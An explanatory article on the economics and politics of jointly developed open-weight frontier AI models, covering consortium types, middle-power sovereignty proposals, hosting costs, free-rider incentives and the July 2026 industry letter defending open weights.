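# Who benefits from jointly developed open-weight frontier models

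## What a jointly developed open-weight model is, and what counts as a benefit

A jointly developed open-weight model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model that several organisations build together and publish for anyone to download and run. The term usually refers to a general-purpose model, which can write, translate, program and answer questions on almost any subject. The most ambitious projects aim to build a frontier model, a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability available at the time. A few companies build most frontier models today, and they generally sell access to the models without releasing them.

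Cost is the main reason to develop an open-weight frontier model jointly. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a research review with contributions from over 100 experts, puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of US dollars. Few companies, and fewer governments, will spend that much on something they then give away. Whether a group should do so, and who would benefit, depends first on what exactly the group gives away.

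### Weights, and what their release permits

The developer of an open-weight model releases a very large file of numbers called weights. A modern AI model is a neural network, a set of simple computing units joined by connections, and each weight sets the strength of one connection. To train the network, the developer repeatedly runs examples through it, and an algorithm measures the errors in the output and adjusts billions of weights to reduce them. The OECD's *AI Openness* (2025), a primer for policymakers from an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, separates weights from source code because people write source code as instructions, whereas weights are the result of training. Anyone who has the weights, a description of the network's structure and a program to do the arithmetic can run the model.

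An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. Users can run it on their own machines, which keeps confidential data there. They can also test it for flaws, train it further on legal texts or a language the developer neglected, and keep using it after the developer raises prices or loses interest.

Being able to download a model does not always mean being free to use it for any purpose. The licences for Meta's Llama models, for example, restrict some uses, although *Beyond the Binary* (2026) notes that such terms are often hard to enforce. A company can publish the weights of a closed model at any time, but nobody can recall weights once copies are in circulation. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) treats this asymmetry as one of the defining features of managing the risks of open-weight models.

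With paid access, the provider keeps the weights on its own servers, and customers send requests through an app or an application programming interface (API), which lets one program call another. Customers need no special hardware or staff to maintain it. The provider sees the requests, sets the price and can change or withdraw the model. Governments can also interrupt the service. In mid-2026 a US export-control directive temporarily restricted access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two models from the American laboratory Anthropic, as Shivam reported in *Open AI models gain industry support, but security commitments diverge* (2026).

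The two routes overlap, because open weights let many companies become hosts, which run a model on their own servers and sell access to it. The OECD found that about 55% of the models commercially available through an API in April 2025 had open weights. Many people who use an open-weight model therefore pay for it much as they would for a closed one. Their benefit is that they can move to another host and keep the same model.

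Companies and newspapers often call these models "open source", which usually overstates what the developer has published. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, counts an AI system as open source only if users are free to use, study, modify and share it for any purpose. The developer must also publish the parameters, the complete code for training and running the system, and enough information about the data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. The developer does not have to publish the data itself, and *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026) links that allowance to a continuing debate over what should count as "source" in AI.

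Few well-known releases reach this standard. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compared sixteen notable open releases and found none that came with the data information the definition requires. Mozilla also describes a fuller release by a Swiss public consortium, which published the weights, data and training code of its national model. The difference matters when counting benefits because weights alone let a user adapt a model but not rebuild it or make its successor. If the group behind a joint model dissolves, people who hold only the weights keep a model that slowly goes out of date, while people who also have the code and the data information could continue developing it if they found the money.

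### Where the money goes

Bengio and colleagues divide development into stages that use very different resources. Developers first collect and clean the training data, removing duplicates and harmful material, which can take a great deal of human labour. In the next stage, base training or pre-training, they run billions or trillions of examples through the network over weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model, which has broad knowledge but does not yet behave as a dependable assistant. Base training is the most expensive stage of training, and the one that most small countries and firms cannot pay for alone.

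Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant, an agent or a specialist. The developer trains it on selected examples, rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. This takes a moderate amount of computing and a lot of skilled labour, although artificially generated data is reducing the labour. Bengio and colleagues attribute a growing share of recent progress to post-training and to extra computing when the model is used. A consortium that budgets only for a base model therefore omits much of what makes current systems useful.

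Inference is running a trained model to get answers. Training a model is a one-time cost, but each request adds an inference cost. In a closed service, the provider pays for both and tries to recover the money through its prices. With an open-weight model, the builders pay for training, and whoever runs the model pays for inference.

The cost of running a model can still be significant despite falling prices. Mozilla reports that the lowest price for a model in the class of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, fell about sixtyfold in 45 months. But reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer, use more computing for each request. Mozilla also reports that the Chinese developer DeepSeek raised its list prices in August 2026, the first such rise for an open model.

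### What makes a project joint

Three questions decide whether a project is joint in a way that affects who benefits: who pays, who does the work, and who decides.

Partners can contribute cash, computing time, data or staff. They may work on every stage or only one, and a partner that supplies test questions for post-training has much less influence on the model than one that runs base training. The decisions include which data to train on, which languages and skills to prioritise, and which licence to release the model under.

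*Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) answers that last question with a demanding criterion from Elinor Ostrom, a Nobel laureate in economics who studied how communities manage shared fisheries and forests. Ostrom's criterion is that most people affected by the rules should be able to take part in changing them. In a company, by contrast, the owners set the rules. A project can fail this criterion and still produce a model that many people find useful, so who controls a model and who benefits from it are separate questions.

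The answers to the three questions sort the projects into four types:

- **Single-sponsor coalition.** One company supplies most of the resources and keeps the main decisions, while partners add data or expertise, as in the Nemotron Coalition that the chip maker NVIDIA (2026) launched in March.
- **Company consortium.** Several firms split the bill and govern the project together, an idea that Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, took up in *The inevitable need for an open model consortium*.
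- **Public consortium.** Public bodies provide money or supercomputers and researchers do the work, as in BigScience, the collaboration that built the language model BLOOM.
- **Federated project.** Participants keep their own data and machines, train locally and exchange only weights, as in the AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry*.

In practice, projects mix these features. For instance, a federated project may run on public money, and a single sponsor may give its partners real influence. Some groups with similar names belong to none of the four types. NVIDIA and more than 30 other companies formed the Open Secure AI Alliance in July 2026, but according to Shivam its purpose is to build and share security tools, not to train a common model.

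### Who can gain or lose

Seven groups have something at stake.

| Party | How it could gain | How it could lose |
|---|---|---|
| Chip makers | Free models create demand for the hardware that runs them | They spend money on a model that others would have built anyway |
| Cloud firms and hosts | They sell the running of a model they may not have paid to train | Rival hosts offer the same model and push prices down |
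| Consortium members | They share the cost and may get early access or a say in the design | They pay, while competitors get the result free |
| Downstream developers, who build products on models made by others | They can skip base training | They carry the cost of running the model and depend on someone else for the next version |
| End users | Services become cheaper, more private or available in more languages | Support and safeguards may be weaker |
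| Closed laboratories | They can study and reuse the published work | They lose customers or have to cut prices |
| People outside the market, who neither build nor buy | They share in better research and public services | They suffer fraud or attacks by people who misuse the model |

One organisation can appear in several rows. NVIDIA sells chips, rents out computing and sponsors a coalition. In a November 2026 episode of *Interconnects*, Lambert described NVIDIA's interest in open models as avoiding a market where a few large customers hold the power and develop their own chips. Closed laboratories also take different positions on open weights. Google and OpenAI, which also publish some open models, backed the July 2026 letter from NVIDIA and others defending open weights, but Anthropic did not.

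The OECD found that the Netherlands and Singapore were major locations for hosting open-weight models although they had fewer developers of their own. Income from hosting a model can therefore go to countries that had no part in building it, rather than to those that did.

### The test of benefit

A party benefits from a joint model if it is better off than it would have been without the joint model, after its own costs. In symbols:

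gain = (V₁ − C₁) − (V₀ − C₀)

V₁ is the value a party gets from the AI available to it when the joint model exists, and C₁ is everything it gives up or suffers as a result, including membership fees, hardware, staff time and harm from misuse. V₀ and C₀ are the same quantities if nobody had built the joint model. The party benefits if V₁ − C₁ is greater than V₀ − C₀. Value includes things that are hard to price, such as control over confidential data.

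Most of the difficulty lies in the second bracket, the baseline. Without a joint model, companies would usually use some other AI. Mint's *The race to build an American alternative to cheap AI from China* (2026) describes companies that have already turned to Chinese open-weight models because they are often much cheaper. A company that switches from one of these to a joint model of equal quality and price gains only from the change of origin, for example by avoiding political complications. The baseline also has to include what the consortium's members would otherwise have done with their money. If one of them would have published a good open model on its own, the consortium deserves credit only for the improvement over that model. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the joint model, so every estimate of benefit rests partly on a guess.

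The same comparison applies to harm. Marginal risk is the risk a release adds beyond what people could already do without it. Bengio and colleagues caution that small increases from successive releases can add up to a substantial one, so assessing each release separately may understate the total.

The test does not depend on who paid for the model. A free rider, a party that uses a shared good without paying for it, can gain more than a member. It can also gain very little. Suppose, with invented figures, that a university spends its entire AI services budget of €100,000 a year on a closed model, which saves staff time that the university values at €250,000 a year. A consortium then publishes a model of equal quality, and the university downloads it for free.

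To serve all its staff and students, the university would have to lease a server for €90,000 a year and hire an engineer for €80,000. Keeping its data on campus would be worth another €20,000. It could instead buy access to the same model from a host for €90,000.

| Option | Value | Yearly cost | Net value | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed model through an API (today) | €250,000 | €100,000 | €150,000 | none |
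| Joint model on its own server | €270,000 | €170,000 | €100,000 | −€50,000 |
| Joint model through a host | €250,000 | €90,000 | €160,000 | +€10,000 |

The university cannot afford the second option and would be worse off with it. Its best choice is to use the host, which leaves it €10,000 better off. The published weights were free, but they saved the university only the part of the old price that did not pay for running the model.

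In Mozilla's 2026 survey of 1,411 developers, 27% named high infrastructure or computing costs as a challenge with open models, more than named any other challenge. Most organisations also lack the engineering team needed to run an open model securely and reliably, Mozilla said in September 2026 when it announced a project with the Quebec AI institute Mila to make open models easier to operate. Smaller models need less hardware but are less capable. On the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a composite of capability tests, the best model that runs on a single graphics chip scored 23 points below the top model.

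Suppose a second university already has spare machines and an engineer on its payroll, so running the joint model costs it only €20,000 a year in electricity and upkeep. Its net value rises from €150,000 to €250,000. The same free download is worth €100,000 a year to this university, ten times what the first one gains.

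## The case that smaller countries, firms and universities gain most

The two universities in the last example gained very different amounts from the same free model because they started from different positions. Supporters of public investment in AI make a similar argument about whole countries. A company that can train its own frontier model gains little when someone else publishes one. A country, firm or university that cannot has to buy access on the seller's terms, so a free model improves its position much more. The argument has three premises:

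1. Most countries, firms and universities cannot train a frontier model alone.
2. Those that rent closed models instead risk price rises, withdrawal of the model and interference by a foreign government.
3. A shared open-weight model is something they can inspect, adapt to their own languages and keep running.

### Why few can train a frontier model alone

Most of the writing on the first premise concerns middle powers, countries that have money and skills but cannot match the United States or China in AI on their own. The policy brief *Airbus for AI* (Tan, Jackson and colleagues, 2025) explains why national programmes in countries such as Canada, Germany and Japan have not produced a competitor to the leading American and Chinese companies. A government that spends $30 million on a public model, or $500 million on a data centre, is spending too little to compete, and it often duplicates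 its neighbours' work. Public laboratories have powerful supercomputers but lack risk capital and people who can turn a model into a product, so few people use the results. Governments also support private companies, but foreign firms can buy those companies. The US chip maker AMD, for example, acquired the Finnish start-up Silo AI, which had benefited from publicly funded supercomputers.

The gap in spending is now very large. *Middle power AI agency* (2026), an article from the Washington research institute Brookings, puts the expected capital spending of five US technology companies at more than $700 billion in 2026. The European Union's programme for AI "gigafactories", or very large computing centres, offers up to €10 billion of public money and aims to attract at least €20 billion from investors.

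These totals overstate the cost of training one model, because they include the servers that the companies use to sell their services. Tan and colleagues mention a price of $2 billion for a leading frontier model. A university or small firm could not come close to affording that, but Germany or Japan could. But they would have to pay again for each successor and compete with the leading laboratories for staff. For the larger middle powers, the first premise therefore depends more on whether they would keep spending the money than on whether they have it.

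### What a country risks by renting

The evidence for price rises is mixed. Customers who rented access to models have mostly done well so far, because the price of a given level of ability has fallen steeply. The concern is that sellers will raise prices once customers find it hard to leave. *Position: If open source is to win, it must go public* (Tan, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) describes how this can happen with coding assistants. Companies sell cheap subscriptions that work only through their own software, which records how programmers work, and they charge several times as much for access through an API. Free offers can also end, as when the Chinese company Alibaba withdrew the free version of its assistant Qwen Code in April 2026.

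The US directive on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 is a clear example of a foreign government withdrawing access to models. Issued on 12 June 2026, it barred all foreign nationals from using the two models, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order cited national security but gave no details. Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards, but disputed that this justified a recall. Because it could not check users' nationality in real time, the company switched both models off for everyone. The Commerce Department later lifted the controls, and access began to return on 1 July (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*).

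The interruption lasted less than three weeks and Anthropic's other models stayed available, so probably few customers suffered lasting harm. American customers lost access too, but the episode showed that the US government can cut off foreign users of a leading model within a day. European politicians now treat this as a reason to act. At a Paris conference in December 2026, European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen cited American and Chinese restrictions on technology as grounds for investing where dependence is most dangerous, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race*.

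An organisation with its own copy of an open-weight model would have kept working through such an order. But a government can still forbid a developer in its territory from publishing a model, which is one reason to spread a project over several countries. It can also restrict sales of the chips that run the model, as the United States did in 2025 when it required licences to sell Nvidia's H20 chip to China, a decision it later reversed.

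### What holding a copy allows

The most concrete benefit is better models for smaller languages. Swedish researchers trained their own model, GPT-SW3, because ChatGPT performed poorly in Swedish and other Scandinavian languages. *Position* lists similar projects for French, Finnish and Norwegian, and notes that each used public computing time that could have gone to a larger joint effort. With a shared base model, each country could skip base training and spend its money on texts and post-training in its own language. Hindustan Times' *Two sides to China's open AI proposal* makes the same argument for the Global South, whose languages and public services are not a commercial priority for a few Californian companies.

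Inspection is harder to guarantee. Tan and colleagues warn that without the training data, outsiders can only observe what a model does and cannot verify its developer's safety claims. The third premise therefore fully holds only if the consortium also publishes information about its data.

A copy of a model also keeps its developer's choices. The Hindustan Times article makes this point about President Xi Jinping's proposal that the BRICS+ countries pool computing power and build shared models. Chinese rules require models to align with state objectives, and the article says a model built with Beijing as the lead partner is unlikely to avoid them. Later training can change some of a model's behaviour, but a country that wants different values in the model from the start needs a say in building it.

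### The Airbus for AI proposal

Airbus is a precedent for governments sharing the cost and the decisions. In the late 1960s European governments saw that their separate aircraft makers could not compete with Boeing, so they pooled money and divided the work. France specialised in avionics and final assembly, Germany in fuselages, Britain in wings and Spain in tail sections.

In the Airbus brief, Tan and colleagues judge the ways in which a country can obtain advanced AI today:

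| Route | Competitive with leading models? | Public value? | Protects sovereignty? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Import closed models | Yes | No, companies keep most of the value | No |
| Import open models | Partly: cheap, but not the best | Yes | Partly: production stays abroad |
| Support national companies | Partly: some business customers | Partly: no public accountability | Partly: foreign firms may buy them |
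| Fund national laboratories | No | Yes | Yes |
| Fund research consortia | No | Yes | Yes |

No route meets every criterion. One proposed alternative is a "Public AI Company" in which Canada, France, Germany, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and other middle powers would combine their existing programmes. Each country would nominate at least one organisation, which could be a company such as France's Mistral or a public laboratory such as Japan's RIKEN. The members would train base models together, share computing power and experts, and sell access through one API under a common brand.

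Each national organisation would then adapt the model to local languages and culture and run it in local data centres. Tan and colleagues compare these organisations to national airlines, which fly the same aircraft under their own names. The company would start with four laboratories rather than twenty, and would not train a frontier model at first. Ten people could build a first product from existing open models in three months, using about 100,000 hours on graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI computing, costing about $150,000.

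It is less clear what the company would give away. Tan and colleagues promise frontier models and the APIs to serve them, but they describe open source as a way of producing things, not a business model, and do not commit the company to publishing its weights. They come closest when they suggest that, if members operate as regulated utilities, regulators could tie approval of new investment to open-weight releases.

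Two months after the brief, Joshua Tan and Jacob Taylor, a fellow at Brookings, went further in a Taipei Times article, proposing an international laboratory that would train a family of open-source base models and make them freely available. They argued that national laboratories, universities and companies such as Mistral and Canada's Cohere could then move up to 70% of their base-training budgets to post-training, distribution and specialised uses.

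Taylor and Tan do not show how they reached 70%, but a simple calculation shows what it would require. Suppose n laboratories each spend an amount P on base training today. Each moves a share s of that money to other work and pays the rest into a joint training run. The budget of the joint run is

n × (1 − s) × P

If each laboratory saves 70% of the P it would spend alone (s = 0.7), four laboratories have 1.2P between them, slightly more than each spends alone, and two have only 0.6P. The four founding laboratories in the Airbus brief could free most of their base-training money or build a much larger model, but not both. Twenty laboratories could raise 6P with the same saving, but they would face the coordination problems that led the brief to recommend four. These figures don't show whether pooled computing power is enough to get close to the frontier.

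On 2 December 2026 France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Finland, Luxembourg and Poland launched the European Future AI Initiative, a project with some of these features. According to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI*, a consortium of states will pool computing time and own a non-profit laboratory, which will hire the researchers and choose the projects. The French presidency expects the first phase to raise over €1 billion in money and in-kind contributions, and private partners have pledged €800 million of support over five years. The seven countries are also considering contributing 100 million GPU hours a year.

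The laboratory plans to work on models of the physical world and tools for science rather than directly on a general-purpose frontier model. Its founders speak of open science but have not decided the terms on which they will release models or weights, so universities and firms outside the project cannot yet know what they will gain.

### Whether free weights mean access

All of this assumes that an organisation with the weights can use them. For the largest models, most cannot. Suppose a consortium publishes a model with 2.8 trillion parameters. Users can save memory by rounding each parameter to 4 bits, at some cost in accuracy, but the machine still has to hold all of them:

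2.8 trillion × 4 bits = 11.2 trillion bits

11.2 trillion bits ÷ 8 bits per byte = 1.4 trillion bytes, or 1.4 terabytes

That is more than forty times the memory of a laptop with 32 gigabytes. Nvidia's newest data-centre chips have up to 288 gigabytes of fast memory each, and the older H100 has 80. Dividing the memory by these figures and rounding up gives the minimum number of chips:

| Bits per parameter | Memory for the weights | Chips with 288 GB | Chips with 80 GB |
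|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.4 TB | 5 | 18 |
| 8 | 2.8 TB | 10 | 35 |
| 16 | 5.6 TB | 20 | 70 |

These are minimum figures because the model also needs working memory for every conversation it handles. In practice, an operator would probably use a server with eight of the newest chips, which has about 2.3 terabytes of memory. If the parameters take 4 bits each, that leaves 0.9 terabytes free. Many large models use only some of their parameters for each word they produce. This reduces the computing but not the memory required, since the next word may need different parameters.

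In the Airbus brief, 100,000 GPU hours cost about $150,000, or $1.50 an hour. At that rate, running eight chips all year (about 70,000 GPU hours) would cost roughly $105,000, or €90,000. This matches the server lease that made self-hosting a bad deal for the first university. The newest chips probably rent for more, and an organisation that needs a reliable service would want a second server.

In *Position*, Tan and colleagues call weights on their own "inert", since only a small group with money, chips and engineers can put them to use. Published weights are a public good in the economic sense, because nobody can be prevented from using them and one person's use does not leave less for others. The computing power needed to run them is not a public good. The paper compares this to a library whose books are free but whose catalogue has become so large that readers must hire a guide to find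 anything.

Tan and colleagues conclude from this that open-source AI needs "public AI" to support it. They argue that governments should pay for data, post-training and inference as well as base training, and that publicly accountable institutions should host the models. Everyone, including researchers without resources, should be able to use and adapt competitive models, and private companies should commit to openness, safety and community control.

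As evidence that public computing power matters, they compare downloads in January 2026. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B had about 6 million, against 900,000 for Pythia and 170,000 for OLMo 3 7B, which non-profits developed. But CLAP, an audio model that the non-profit LAION trained with the help of public supercomputers, had 14 million. CLAP is a specialised model and far cheaper to train than a frontier system, so its popularity does not show that public computing can make a frontier model popular.

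Tan and colleagues also take seriously the objection that public projects tend to be slow and open to capture, where one party gains control of a shared project or most of its value. They respond by citing successes such as GPS and the physics laboratory CERN, which show that public institutions can do such work well, though not how often they do.

### Ways around the cost of running a model

The simplest way around the memory requirement is to use a smaller model. Developers can run a large model on many questions and train a small one to imitate its answers, a method called distillation. The small model learns some of the large one's abilities. At 4 bits per parameter, the weights of a model with 70 billion parameters take up 35 gigabytes and fit on one data-centre chip, while those of a model with 8 billion take up 4 gigabytes and fit on a laptop.

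Open weights make distillation easier because nobody can cut off access to the large model, although its licence must still permit distillation. OpenAI, by contrast, forbids customers to use its models' output to develop competing models. So a university could benefit from a huge joint model that it never runs, as long as someone else distils it.

Small models are already useful where confidentiality matters more than peak ability. Bayes Impact explains in *Sovereign AI for public services* that many of its government partners cannot send citizens' data to a cloud API, so it built a platform on open models, such as Google's Gemma 4, that the institutions host themselves. Mozilla and Mila's project will offer organisations a ready-made package for running open models on their own machines, and an open standard that lets users replace any part of it. Mozilla put in the first $5 million, and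 the hardware company Hypertec is adding $1 million.

The second reply is to leave the hardware to commercial hosts. The French developer Mistral now offers open models on servers in its customers' own region and plans up to one gigawatt of computing capacity by 2030 (*In-region inference, open models, and new European infrastructure for sovereign AI*, 2026). Commercial hosts can close or change their terms, as Tan and colleagues object, but a customer can move an open model to another host, so losing a host is much less serious than losing access to a closed model. Switching is harder when a model is so large, or has so few users, that only one or two hosts find it profitable to run.

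Public hosting is meant for cases like this. The Public AI Inference Utility, a non-profit service, opened in September 2025 with Apertus, the Swiss national model, and SEA-LION, a Southeast Asian model from Singapore. Users type questions into a website, and developers connect through an API. Software sends each request to one of several computing clusters provided by public and private partners, according to Public AI's *About the Inference Utility* (2025). Taylor and Tan list Apertus's partners, including Amazon Web Services in Switzerland, Exoscale in Austria, Cudo Compute in Norway and public computing centres in Switzerland and Australia. Donated computing time and advertising support free use. The organisers plan to sell premium tiers and hope that governments will provide stable funding.

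Public AI says the service gained more than 15,000 users in its first week. *How Public AI delivers sovereign LLM inference on AWS and Intel*, a later account by Jourdan, Bailón Humpert and colleagues, reports thousands of active users a day. AWS and Intel employees wrote it with Tan, partly to promote their companies' products, and it includes no independent measurements. The audience is still much smaller than the hundreds of millions who use the main commercial services.

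The largest Apertus model has 70 billion parameters, one fortieth as many as in the calculation above, so running it on donated machines is weak evidence that donations could support a frontier model. The Utility also does not use people's conversations for training by default. This protects their privacy but gives up the feedback that Tan and colleagues, in *Position*, count among the closed laboratories' main advantages.

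The Utility also relies in part on a US company. Jourdan and colleagues write that the Utility's Apertus service runs in an AWS data centre in Zurich, which keeps users' data in Switzerland but leaves an American firm in charge of the machines. In the Airbus brief, Tan and colleagues criticise "sovereign" products from large cloud companies for this lack of control. The Utility is less exposed than those products' customers because it has other hosts and Apertus's weights are public.

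### The objection that middle powers should specialise

The Brookings article accepts that dependence on American and Chinese AI is dangerous, but recommends that middle powers spend most of their effort on AI for hospitals, power grids, railways, ports, telecommunications and defence, where they have more to offer. Chinese developers already publish models close to the frontier that cost users very little, which weakens the commercial case for another general-purpose model. In these sectors, regulators may refuse a Chinese supplier at any price, and reliability and operational data matter more than the model's raw ability. Where a foreign open-weight model can be adapted securely and cheaply, the article recommends using it rather than duplicating it for symbolic reasons.

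Governments could support joint development by promising to buy the results. EU public authorities spend about €2 trillion a year on goods, services and works, far more than any AI subsidy. Japan's Noetra initiative, which has 44 investors and is developing models for robots and industry, would be a starting point for cooperation.

The Brookings proposal also includes shared training runs and a common base on which companies, universities and governments would build. The disagreement is about priorities, and it is smaller than it appears. Brookings estimates that a credible industrial effort would cost several hundred billion dollars over several years. A $2 billion training run would be at most about 1% of that, so the two plans compete more for engineers, chips and political attention than for money.

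Supporters of a joint model reply that a country can specialise in industrial uses and still depend on whoever makes the underlying model. *'Middle Power Leverage' is a Trap for Europe's Industrial AI* (Caffarra, 2026) makes this argument against a related plan, in which American companies supply the models and Europe supplies the factories. A model built into a factory would need access to its processes, trade secrets, prices and contracts to be useful. Once the factory depends on that model and its servers, it has no good alternative and loses its bargaining power. Caffarra does not expect contracts to protect the factory for long, and points out that European businesses once trusted app stores and search engines to treat them fairly.

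Caffarra's argument is strongest against closed models that a foreign company runs. A factory that adapts a downloaded Chinese or American model can keep its data on site and go on using the version it has. It depends on the foreign developer only for later versions, but the developer may stop publishing them, as Meta has reportedly done with its Llama family. A joint model would give the factory a second source, and so a better bargaining position, even if it never switched.

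Whether this justifies paying for a joint model depends on how much worse the model would be than the alternatives. The Centre for Future Generations recommends that public buyers favour European open-weight models where they clearly benefit sovereignty, such as in cybersecurity, public services and research, but not where closed models remain much better. A joint model would not end the dependence on chips. Noetra plans to train on about 27,500 Nvidia GPUs, and Brookings acknowledges that this leaves the project subject to US jurisdiction.

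## The case that companies should share the cost of an open model

Companies, like governments, worry about losing access to models. Many build products on open-weight models that someone else paid for, and they cannot be sure that anyone will keep publishing good ones. In April 2026, Nathan Lambert argued in Interconnects that these companies will eventually have to pay for the models through a consortium.

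### Lambert's argument

Lambert wrote after a conversation with Percy Liang, a Stanford professor who leads Marin, a fully open model project. His argument has four steps:

1. The cost of training a competitive model is rising from millions of dollars to billions. Few companies can afford that, and non-profits have already begun to drop out.
2. The better models become, the more a company can earn by selling them, so it gives up more by publishing its best one. Companies will keep releasing smaller models for customers to adapt, but fewer and fewer will release anything near the frontier.
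3. Meanwhile, more companies come to rely on open models and want to be sure of the next version.
4. Few of these companies could pay for a frontier model alone, but many would pay a tenth of the cost, or a fiftieth if enough others joined. In return they would get some say in the design, such as the sizes of the models, and early access so that they could prepare their own tools.

Lambert supports the second step by pointing to well-known researchers leaving Alibaba's Qwen team and the American non-profit Ai2, and to Meta's shift away from Llama. He also doubts that the Chinese start-ups Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Z.ai can keep paying for ever larger training runs.

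Chinese developers have not pulled back so far. In almost every month of 2026, the largest Chinese open release had more parameters than the largest American one, according to *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, a Manhattan Institute policy memo by Arpit Gupta, Brandon Fuller and Sean Speer. This does not refute Lambert, who expected the financial pressure to take years to show. But companies have little reason to start paying while free models remain available.

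There is clearer evidence that companies depend on open models. According to *Cui Bono*, from the newsletter AI Central, the Little Tech Association wrote to the White House in July 2026 on behalf of 179 American start-ups, describing access to foreign open-weight models as a matter of commercial survival. However, the start-ups were asking the government not to cut off models they already get for free, and were not offering to pay for a new one.

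Lambert writes that he hates consortia and that his instinct is to expect this one to fail. Every stage of training a model has to fit the others, and the work goes best when a team concentrates on its own needs, but a consortium has to satisfy all its members. A bank might want a small model that runs cheaply on its own servers, while a software company wants a large one that writes code. Lambert still thinks the need for open models will eventually outweigh these difficulties and make a consortium inevitable.

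His conclusion goes further than his argument supports. The four steps show that many companies would be better off if a consortium existed, but not that any particular company would choose to pay for it.

### Why a company might let others pay

Suppose, with invented figures, that a model costs $2 billion to build and is worth $300 million to each of ten firms once it is published. Together the firms value it at $3 billion, which is $1 billion more than it costs. No firm would build it alone, because that would mean spending $2 billion to get $300 million. If all ten split the cost equally, each pays $200 million and comes out $100 million ahead.

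Now take one of the ten firms, which expects the other nine to go ahead without it:

| The firm's choice | Value of the model | Payment | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Join, so that ten firms pay | $300 million | $200 million | $100 million |
| Stay out, so that nine firms pay | $300 million | nothing | $300 million |

Anyone can download the weights, so a firm that stays out gets the same model and saves its $200 million share. The other nine then pay about $222 million each and still gain about $78 million net, so they have good reason to continue.

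But every firm can reason this way. With seven payers, each pays $286 million and comes out only $14 million ahead. With six, each would pay $333 million and lose money. The project can therefore have at most three free riders, and all ten firms would like to be among them, but if too many try, nobody gets the model.

The usual remedy is to give members something that outsiders don't get. Let v be the value of the published model to a firm, b the value of the benefits reserved for members, and c the firm's share of the cost. A member ends up with v + b − c and a free rider with v, so joining pays only if

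v + b − c > v, which simplifies to b > c

These benefits must be worth more than $200 million to each firm if there are ten members, or more than $40 million if there are fifty. The value of the model itself does not affect these thresholds. A better model does not attract more members, because outsiders get the improvement too.

Adding members lowers each firm's share of the cost but not the total. A $2 billion model costs ten firms $200 million each or fifty firms $40 million each, and in both cases the benefits reserved for members have to be worth $2 billion altogether. Early access costs little to extend to fifty firms, but it gives each of them less of a lead over its competitors. Each firm also has less influence over the design, since a firm with one vote in fifty will rarely get its way.

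If the $300 million builds up evenly over the eighteen months before a better model replaces this one, getting the model six months before everyone else is worth roughly $100 million. That is more than enough for a group of fifty but only half of what a group of ten needs. Ten members would have to keep the model to themselves for twelve of the eighteen months, which would make it hardly an open model. The first months are probably worth more than the last, in which case a shorter lead would be enough.

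The formula assumes that the model gets built whether or not the firm joins. If there is a probability p that the project fails without it, the firm should join when

b + p × v > c

Let p be the chance that the firm's contribution decides whether the model gets built. With ten members and no member benefits, the firm should pay only if p is above two thirds, since it is risking $200 million for a model worth $300 million. With fifty members, its share falls to $40 million and p needs to be only about 13%, but one firm in fifty is much less likely to decide the outcome.

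A consortium can raise p by promising to start only when every planned member has signed. But this promise is hard to keep, because once nine of ten firms have signed, they would do better to go ahead without the tenth than to give up, and the tenth firm knows this.

### What happens to prices when anyone can sell the model

The builders of an open model cannot set its price, because any company with servers can host it. Gupta, Fuller and Speer list hosts ranging from Amazon and Microsoft to specialists such as Together AI and Fireworks, and argue that competition among them pushes prices towards the cost of computing.

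The hosts all run the same model, so they can compete only on price, speed and service. Buyers can switch hosts easily because they don't have to test their products again from scratch. If one host charges much more than the model costs to run, another can undercut it and still make a profit. Hosts keep undercutting each other until the price covers little more than chips, electricity, staff and a normal return.

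An open model also puts competitive pressure on closed laboratories, but only for tasks it does well enough. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, acknowledged this in July 2026, writing that open weights strengthen competition "at least for some use cases". Customers who need the best model available still have to pay what its owner charges.

Low prices are good for buyers but bad for whoever paid for training. Suppose, again with invented figures, that running the model costs $1 per million tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Over the model's life, customers buy a billion batches of a million tokens. To recover $2 billion, the sellers would have to add $2 to the price of every batch:

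$2 billion ÷ 1 billion batches = $2 per batch

A host that helped pay for the model would need to charge $3, while a host that paid nothing could charge just over $1 and take the customers. Members therefore cannot expect to earn back the cost of training by selling access. They have to benefit by using the cheap model themselves or by selling something people need alongside it.

### The July 2026 letter

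Many of the companies that would gain from cheap models have publicly said they want them. On 24 July 2026, while the US government was considering restrictions on some Chinese models, a group led by Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta published an open letter, which Microsoft posted as *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026).

Like Lambert, the signatories argue for open weights because they offer access and independence from any one supplier. They add that open weights let companies compete at every level, from chips and cloud computing to applications, and save expensive frontier models for the hardest problems. They accept that open weights carry risks but argue that a ban would be the wrong response.

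They ask the government to expand access to computing for start-ups and researchers, and to invest in shared data sets, tools and tests. They also want it to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models and to protect lawful distillation.

Constantin (2026) reported in *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't* that the letter had 25 signatories at launch, including IBM, Mistral, Palantir, Hugging Face, Mozilla and the Linux Foundation. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were missing. A day later, Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026) listed 32, including OpenAI. Google and SpaceX signed within days, and by 3 August Microsoft listed more than 270, including Amazon. Of the major American developers of closed models, only Anthropic did not sign.

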